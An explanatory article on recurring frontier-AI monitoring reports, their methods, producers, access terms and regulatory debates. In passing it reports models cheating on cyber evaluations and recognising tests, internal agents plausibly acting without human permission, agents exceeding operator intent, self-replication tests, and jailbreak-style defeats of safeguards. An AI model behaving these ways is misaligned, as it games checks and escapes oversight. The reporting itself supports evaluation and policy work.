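# Periodic monitoring reports on frontier AI capabilities: what they track, how they measure it and how they are published

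## What monitoring reports are and what they contain

A monitoring report on frontier AI is a recurring publication in which an organisation measures what many of the most capable AI models can do, using a stated, consistent method so that readers can see change over time. Most reports focus on abilities that could cause serious harm: attacking computer systems, assisting work on biological or chemical weapons, and operating for long periods without human direction. The best-known example is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, published on 18 December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the Institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are evolving. In China, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI publishes quarterly reports, beginning with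 the third quarter of 2025, and Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes numbered risk analyses.

By definition, a monitoring report recurs, covers many models and keeps the same method. Because it recurs, readers can see how far models have moved since the last edition as well as where they stand now. Covering many models lets readers distinguish a change across the field from one developer's good release. The stable method matters most, because scores also rise when testers write easier tasks, allow more attempts or build better tools around a model, and readers can't distinguish these causes from progress in the models by comparing two scores alone.

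The Trends Report does not yet strictly meet the definition. It says the aim is to publish regular editions, but the AI Security Institute's blog listed no second edition in late November 2026, and none was out by early December. The first edition still justifies the name because it covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and so already contains a series of measurements over time.

### Basic terms

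A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers apply to many models. For example, SWE-bench is a public collection of real software-engineering problems, and a model's score is the share it solves.

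Many evaluations now test agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools instead of only answering questions. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A score on an agent task therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. The AI Security Institute found that the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold in late 2024, when the difference was largest.

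An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The Institute reserves the term "open-source" for models whose code and training data are also public. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or running a second model that checks its answers. Anyone who holds the parameters of an open-weight model can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off the checks. A monitoring report therefore needs to measure capability and safeguards separately, because a model that refuses a dangerous request from an ordinary user may still be able to carry it out.

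### Documents that resemble monitoring reports

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the Institute cites, covers a single release. The developer chooses the tests and may choose different ones for its next model. Concordia AI built its monitoring platform partly because it considers that developers' assessments of their own models lack a common standard and independent verification, and that occasional outside tests do not track changes over time.

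Reports on those occasional outside tests are a second kind of document. The AI Security Institute has published many of them. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2026, it assessed the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and worked with its American counterpart again to assess those of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A one-off test can compare a model with earlier ones, but the evaluator does not promise to run the same comparison on the next model. For example, the Institute noted that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyber-attacks from beginning to end.

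Some of the Institute's posts fall between a one-off test and a monitoring report. In May 2026 it published an update on how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing, and in July it published a comparison showing how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber work. Each post follows a trend across many models, but on only one question. They update parts of the Trends Report but do not amount to a new edition, because no comparable post has updated the biology results or the survey work at the same time.

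The third kind, syntheses of published research, is the easiest to mistake for monitoring because these reports also recur and contain many of the same charts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of capability, and omits bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

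A synthesis compiles other organisations' results and involves no new testing of models. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter report issued between full editions. Its chart of progress on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark described above, comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its chart of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 very hard questions, comes from the company Scale AI, and its figure for the length of task that agents can complete also comes from another organisation. The Institute measures task length itself, using a method from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, but it also quotes METR's data. Similar figures in a synthesis and a monitoring report may therefore share a source, so a reader needs to trace both to their origin before counting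 them as two pieces of evidence.

According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI released its own synthesis on 1 July 2026, a preliminary report with findings in seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, and he and his co-writers said they gave their report a narrower scope partly to complement the panel's work.

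The fourth kind is the scorecard of company conduct. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies from A to F in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators such as protections for whistleblowers and outside testing of models. The Index meets two parts of the definition because it recurs and covers many developers, but it assesses companies' conduct, not their models' capabilities. A company can earn a good grade for publishing a thorough safety framework whatever its models can do. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, and no company scored above C- for "existential safety", which concerns keeping very advanced systems under control.

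The method also leaves more room for judgement than a test does. Reviewers set their own weights within each domain, and the publisher averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. Much of the evidence comes from public documents, supplemented by a company survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. A low grade can therefore reflect poor practice or poor disclosure. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between editions in 2026, and the cause may be its practices, what it chose to disclose or how the reviewers weighed the evidence.

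### The parts of a report

The Trends Report contains the parts that a reader should look for in any monitoring report. It opens with an executive summary, which gives the findings as short headline sentences with a little supporting detail and pointers to the charts. In one headline the AI Security Institute writes that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, but anyone who quotes it needs two details that it leaves out. First, the doubling refers to the length of cyber tasks, measured in human expert time, that a model completes on half of its attempts. Second, the institute adds in the chapter on agents that eight months is an estimated upper bound, so the real doubling time may be shorter.

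After the summary comes an introduction with the testing approach. It sets out which models the Institute chose and the six areas it tested: cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy skills, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts. It also lists the methods:

- question sets and other tasks that software can grade, including capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable computer system;
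- long written tasks, such as drafting a laboratory protocol;
- agent tasks in simulated environments;
- red-teaming, in which human specialists try to defeat a model's safeguards;
- uplift studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who do not;
- studies of how AI affects its users, for example whether they become emotionally dependent on it.

The Institute cautions that it does not apply every method in every area, and that some methods contributed no results to the published report. The list therefore describes the Institute's whole programme, and readers can find the methods behind a particular finding in the relevant chapter and chart caption. The Institute adds that the report is not a forecast and that it is meant to illustrate broad trends, not to compare named models or developers.

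The domain chapters make up most of the length. They follow a common pattern in which a bold sentence states the finding, a few paragraphs explain why the ability matters, and a chart shows the data. Many charts use a step line to show the best score any model has reached so far. This line never falls, so a new model that scores below the previous best doesn't change it. The captions contain much of the method. In the summary, for instance, the Institute writes that success on its evaluations of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. According to the caption, these figures cover only 11 of the 20 tasks in the Institute's benchmark, and the text beside it describes those tasks as simplified versions of what a model would have to do in the real world.

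The report uses outside data as well as the Institute's own tests. The Institute used data from METR and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. The two ends of that range come from different sets of tasks.

The AI Security Institute lists three limitations in an appendix: success on controlled tasks may not carry over to real settings, the results are a snapshot that may miss recent models, and the tests may understate what models can do at their best. The tests may understate capability because the testers often had no access to the services that let customers train a model further, did not give models as much computing power as they could use while answering, and did not always build a special scaffold for each task. The Institute found further support for this third limitation in the summer of 2026, when it reported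 that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. The 2025 list does not include cheating, which can, when successful, give a model a higher score than its skill warrants. In July 2026 the Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Alongside the limitations, the Institute includes notes on how it presented its data, which affect the meaning of some charts. The charts plot each model at the date its developer first released it, but for some models released before 2025 the Institute tested a later, updated version. If a developer released a model in January and improved it in August, the August version's score would appear at January. Early scores are therefore too high for their dates, which makes improvement look slower than it was, as the Institute acknowledges.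 The Institute also notes that testers sometimes had access to models before public release, or to versions with different safeguards from those the public received, and that it withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

The notes end with the treatment of uncertainty. Unless a caption gives another number, each model attempted each task ten times. A model that succeeds on three attempts has a success rate of 0.3 on that task. The Institute averages these rates over all *n* tasks to get the model's score, takes their standard deviation *s*, a measure of how widely they spread, and computes the standard error as

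*SE* = *s* / √*n*

A hypothetical test with 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4 would have a standard error of 0.4 / √25 = 0.08, or eight percentage points. Two models five points apart on such a test would be hard to rank. The formula treats the tasks as independent, so if several can be solved with the same trick, the true uncertainty is larger than the error bar.

The last part of the report is the glossary, which also contains the four-level difficulty scale for cyber tasks: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The Institute defines an apprentice in the glossary as someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity, but in the executive summary's list of milestones it defines "apprentice-level" as less than one year. The discrepancy is small, but it affects one of the report's most quotable claims, that models have advanced from apprentice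 to expert tasks in two years. Writing the glossary first and checking the summary against it would help producers of such reports avoid this problem.

### The main series compared

Concordia AI's reports cover similar topics in a different form. The first edition tracked models from 15 developers in four domains: cyber-offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. It names the models, scores them largely on existing benchmarks, and combines capability and safety scores into a single risk index. The results are also on an interactive website. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May and an update on 12 August, in which the risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so readers would need to check whether the scoring also changed before attributing the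 rise to the models.

Shanghai AI Laboratory gives its reports version numbers. The first, F1.0, applied a risk management framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, and sorted its results into coloured risk zones. AI45Lab, the group that publishes the series, calls the later F1.5 an incremental update, and recommends that others re-evaluate periodically and version their assessments. Its seven areas include behaviour that the other two series cover lightly or leave out, such as several AI agents colluding in fraud.

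Concordia AI names models and uses known benchmarks, so another team can run the same test on the same model and compare results. But known benchmarks are exposed to contamination, in which their questions enter a model's training data and inflate its score. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which models reproduced up to 35% of the benchmark's text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. The AI Security Institute wrote its main chemistry and biology question sets and keeps them private, which better protects them from contamination. But it doesn't label the models in its charts, so outsiders can't compare its scores with another laboratory's results for the same model.

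METR may be starting another series of monitoring reports. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it published its first Frontier Risk Report between March and June 2026, after gaining access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to non-public information about how the companies use them. The Frontier Risk Report covers the risk from AI agents working inside the developers, which tests of released models do not cover.

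The table sets these series beside the synthesis and the scorecard, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Series and publisher | First edition | Latest edition | Interval | Source of data | Domains covered | Models named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Trends Report, AI Security Institute | December 2025 | The first | "Regular editions" planned, no interval given | Mostly its own tests | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, societal impacts | No |
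| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring reports, Concordia AI | 2025 Q3 | 2026 Q1 (May 2026); platform update in August 2026 | Labelled by quarter | Its own runs of benchmarks | Cyber-offence, biological, chemical, loss of control | Yes |
| Risk analysis reports, Shanghai AI Laboratory (AI45Lab) | F1.0 (2025) | F1.5 | Irregular | Its own tests | Cyber-offence, biology and chemistry, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, collusion | Yes |
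| Frontier Risk Report, METR | 2026 | The first | Not yet established | Internal models and company information | Capabilities, alignment and monitoring of internal agents | Names the four companies |
| International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues | January 2025, after an interim report in May 2024 | February 2026 | Yearly, with Key Updates | Published research | Capabilities, risks, risk management | In some cited results |
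| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | November 2024 | July 2026 | Five to eight months | Public documents and a company survey | Six domains of company conduct | Grades companies |

### Why the reports recur

Before December 2025, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government says it is publishing the findings for transparency and public understanding, and it expects them to inform policy. One report could serve those purposes for a while, but the argument for repeating it is that its contents go out of date quickly.

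The first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and the first Key Update followed by October. In the update's foreword, Bengio wrote that the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace, with significant changes sometimes arriving within weeks. The figures in the update support him. Models released in early 2024 answered fewer than 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and by August 2025 the best answered about 26%. Over roughly a year, the length of software tasks that leading agents completed half the time rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours. A second Key Update, on risk management, came out before the next full edition in February 2026.

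The Key Updates are shorter than the full report and cover fewer topics. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published with the first update, presents it as a way to give policymakers timely evidence while keeping the standards of the main report. Every publisher of a series faces this trade-off, because careful review takes months and the results age in the meantime. Policymakers face a related one, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

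The Trends Report estimates that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every eight months, which gives a sense of how outdated its figures become when the next edition is missing. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. By early December 2026, some fourteen months after the newest models in the report came out, the factor would be about 3.4. This is probably too low, because the AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

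## Who produces the reports and how they get access to models

What developers let a monitoring report's producers see largely determines how recent and detailed the report can be. Any customer can send prompts to a released model through its public interface and read the answers. A developer can also give testers access to a model before release, sometimes as a checkpoint (a copy saved during training), and let them read reasoning that it hides from customers. Companies keep some models for their own staff, and outsiders can test those only by invitation. Company records, such as those showing how employees use AI and how much computing power each training run took, are even harder to get.

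Four kinds of organisation produce these reports: a government directorate, an organisation that tests released models, a non-profit that companies give access to their internal models, and a developer that reports on itself. METR appears twice in the table because it worked under different terms in spring and autumn 2026.

| Work | Who pays | Who picks the testers | What they can see | Basis for access | Who can block or redact |
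|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's tests | British taxpayers | The government | Released and pre-release models | Voluntary agreements | The government decides what to publish |
| Concordia AI's DeepSeek assessment | DeepSeek | DeepSeek chose Concordia AI | One model, through its programming interface | A commission | DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR's donors, with free model use from developers | METR | Internal models and company information | An agreement with each company | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but not veto the report |
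| METR's November 2026 assessment | The same | METR | Anthropic's staff and internal research data | An agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Anthropic | Whatever the company holds | Its own safety policy, plus disclosure law | Anthropic |

### Government institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Taxpayers fund it and the government appoints its head. Adam Beaumont was director at the end of 2025, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. The Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That may be out of date, because the House of Commons now has a committee for a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Institute also says it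 has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models.

No statute gives the Institute that access. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the Institute had tested more than 30 models, and attributed developers' cooperation to tests that are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real risks. The written basis for access is a set of memoranda of understanding between the British government and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each containing a commitment to work with the Institute. Such a memorandum records what the parties intend to do, and a court would not normally enforce it. Developers also benefit from the testing. When the Institute's specialists attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse, they found dozens of weaknesses that the companies could then fix.

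In 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the Institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Developers had agreed to pre-release testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the MPs wanted the next government to name any that had refused.

Parliament has also had trouble reaching the Institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting, and complained that its July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A body inside government answers to ministers first, and MPs also need its cooperation to question its findings.

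The Institute's American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mandate that focused more on industry and national security. The department made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and told it to evaluate American and foreign systems for demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 mandate relied on voluntary agreements for access to American companies' unreleased models, as in Britain. Both institutes can test open-weight models from China without an agreement, because the parameters are public.

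### Released models and paid tests

For its quarterly reports, Concordia AI tests models that developers have already released, so it doesn't need their cooperation. The reports therefore can't cover models before their public release or models that companies keep for internal use. Concordia AI also offers consulting, and in November 2026 it published an assessment that a developer had commissioned.

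Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers one open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Concordia AI tested for cyber-offence, biological risk, chemical risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI ran tests with and without guardrails added around the model, and compared the results with those of the model's predecessor and three rivals: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

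According to Concordia AI, its own staff designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The parties agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek "did not review, revise, or veto the findings" and had no part in approving the evaluation.

These terms address the crudest conflict of interest, in which a client pays more for a better result, but an evaluator may still want the client to come back. Concordia AI also has a second relationship with its client to manage, because it scores DeepSeek's models alongside those of many other developers on its public monitoring platform. Its account covers what DeepSeek did and did not do in this case, not necessarily what the contract allowed, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek could have kept a bad report private.

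The findings are mixed, which counts somewhat in favour of the arrangement. Two are favourable to DeepSeek. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas, and that the model was substantially safer than its predecessor. But Concordia AI also reported that the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their prompts to get past its safeguards. Guardrails improved robustness to such attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the risk.

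Concordia AI cites its "black-box" method, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, as a reason to trust the results. The testers relied less on DeepSeek's help this way, but they also could not compare their findings with DeepSeek's training records or internal tests. This matters because the model often recognised that it was being tested on some well-known benchmarks, and Concordia AI advises caution in reading those results.

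### METR and the models companies keep inside

METR takes no money from AI companies. Donors listed on its website include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

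The AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors, so the two are not fully independent of each other. METR discloses that developers also give it large amounts of free model use. It needs this access for evaluations, research and engineering, and the developers can withdraw it.

METR (2026) sorts the information companies share with it into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

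METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, went further than its earlier work for companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They also told METR what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and dealt with each company as a whole, so METR can repeat it without waiting for a product launch.

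To assess capabilities, METR ran six benchmarks, including four of its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks, and considered the results alongside what the companies had told it. It also drew on a separate exercise, started by an Anthropic employee, in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to test the company's monitoring software. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have begun operating without human permission on a small scale, but could not have withstood a serious effort by the company to stop them.

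METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. It did not ask for their approval, but it made small corrections and additions after hearing their comments. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain reports to companies for approval.

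METR acknowledges the weaknesses of the arrangement. Any company could leave until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have announced the departure. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left before the report was published with four. The option to leave also gave each company some leverage, because METR knew throughout that an unhappy participant could withdraw and not appear in the report.

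Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment, so some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

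METR stands by its conclusions, and its account gives no indication that a company changed them. But the report is better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

### Anthropic's reports on itself

A developer that assesses its own models already has access to them. Anthropic's staff can examine any model, log or training run, and the company pays for the work, chooses who does it and decides what to publish. Its risk reports cover both released and unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, discusses an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. An outsider working through a public interface could not have made that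 comparison. The edition described the situation on 15 July, a delay that Mowshowitz found long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

Anthropic has asked METR to review parts of these reports. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR thought the sample size and the framing of the questions made the results weak evidence about the overall risk. METR added in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report depended substantially on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

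The terms of these reviews varied. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, under an unpaid agreement. It had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, along with Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text. Going by the published terms, DeepSeek paid for its review but did not edit it, so the company that paid had less editorial control.

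A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

The internal version matters because the public one can leave a different impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic said in each version about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic said the effect was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied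 an acceleration of 1.97. Nothing in the public wording was false, but it would have led readers to think Anthropic was further from two than its own staff believed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

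### The November 2026 assessment and its redactions

METR published that review alongside a much larger work, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use, mostly for data analysis.

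On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything behind them, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Its solution was to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

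EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that, under the announced terms, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it set beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into them.

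METR's staff work at Anthropic by agreement, an arrangement Anthropic has compared to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Both have daily contact with staff and records, but a bank examiner represents a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot end the examination because it dislikes the result.

METR's main finding in November was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed how uncertain this was and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes largely from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated scores on Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of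 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis, so the confidence interval leaves out a good deal of the uncertainty, particularly at the lower end.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this guess was substantially uncertain.

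The public could not see some of the evidence behind these figures. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It did so and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

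A right to redact "any non-public information" is broader than the fixed categories that Anthropic announced in October. The work began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Readers have to check the terms in each report rather than rely on the general policy.

Anthropic redacted material about how to build better models faster. Its stated reason is a serious one, since publishing the material could have helped competitors do what METR was assessing as a risk. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's reading on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. This is a large gap, because bottlenecks would decide whether the acceleration continues. He takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than the public one.

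Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to put it together. That uncertainty is also a reason to let more people examine the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had made a similar point weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature, because no settled method exists for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Without a standard, outside assessors rely on judgement, which others can correct only if they can examine the evidence behind it.

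Most of the public saw the finding without these qualifications. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Scripps News, described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting a report at all, and thought Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the redacted material.

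### The dispute over voluntary access

Anthropic chose to share everything that METR saw there, and companies chose to share every unreleased model that the AI Security Institute has tested. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that voluntary access is not enough. The MPs praised the Institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. In their view, a company that cooperates only by choice can still refuse to share an unreleased model, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when a public body's assessment of a model differs from its own. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt a release.

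Access to a model before launch does not include the power to stop its release. In a recent House of Lords exchange reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that the Institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted the Institute to have legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the Institute had tested the models beforehand. The Institute already had access under the voluntary system, so a law guaranteeing only access would not have changed the outcome.

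Ministers have defended the present arrangement mainly by arguing that AI should be regulated at the point of use. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave this answer when asked what the government could do to delay a model that the Institute judged a serious weapons risk, adding that such regulation should work through the laws of each sector. In another written answer in April, on whether to require independent safety assessments, Narayan (2026) said the Institute's role was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions. According to Westminster Brief, when an MP called the voluntary commitments insufficient, the minister again pointed to regulation at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

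These answers don't fully answer the objection. Regulation at the point of use can govern a hospital that adopts an AI system, but it has little effect on a model that only its developer has used so far, and even less on one that the developer never releases. After incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons that the ability to understand, secure and control these systems had to advance with their capabilities. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether it still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering statutory requirements.

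A better case for partnership is what the Institute gains from it. Companies have lent it unreleased models and worked with its staff to find and fix weaknesses, which engineers can do badly if a law forces them to do it. The committee acknowledges that jurisdiction is another difficulty, since most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not reach a model that an American company uses only at home. But partnership works best with companies that already want scrutiny, and the 2024 episode showed that a developer can promise access and then not give it.

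California relies instead on disclosure. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to give outside evaluators access. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the nature of its redactions where it can and keep the full text for five years.

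*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It predicts that the law will generate evidence for later policy, and argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

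Of these regimes, only the European Union's AI Act includes a power to require access to models. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, test them against attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. The European Commission can also evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce these duties with fines began in August 2026.

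Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which also commits them to using qualified independent evaluators unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or they search for an evaluator and find none. Only the Commission and its experts have a legal right to access models, so a non-profit such as METR would still need to be invited by a company or appointed by the Commission. In 2026 the European AI Office invited 20 organisations, including Concordia AI, to a workshop on what qualifications and independence it should require of outside evaluators.

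## Choosing the models and running the tests

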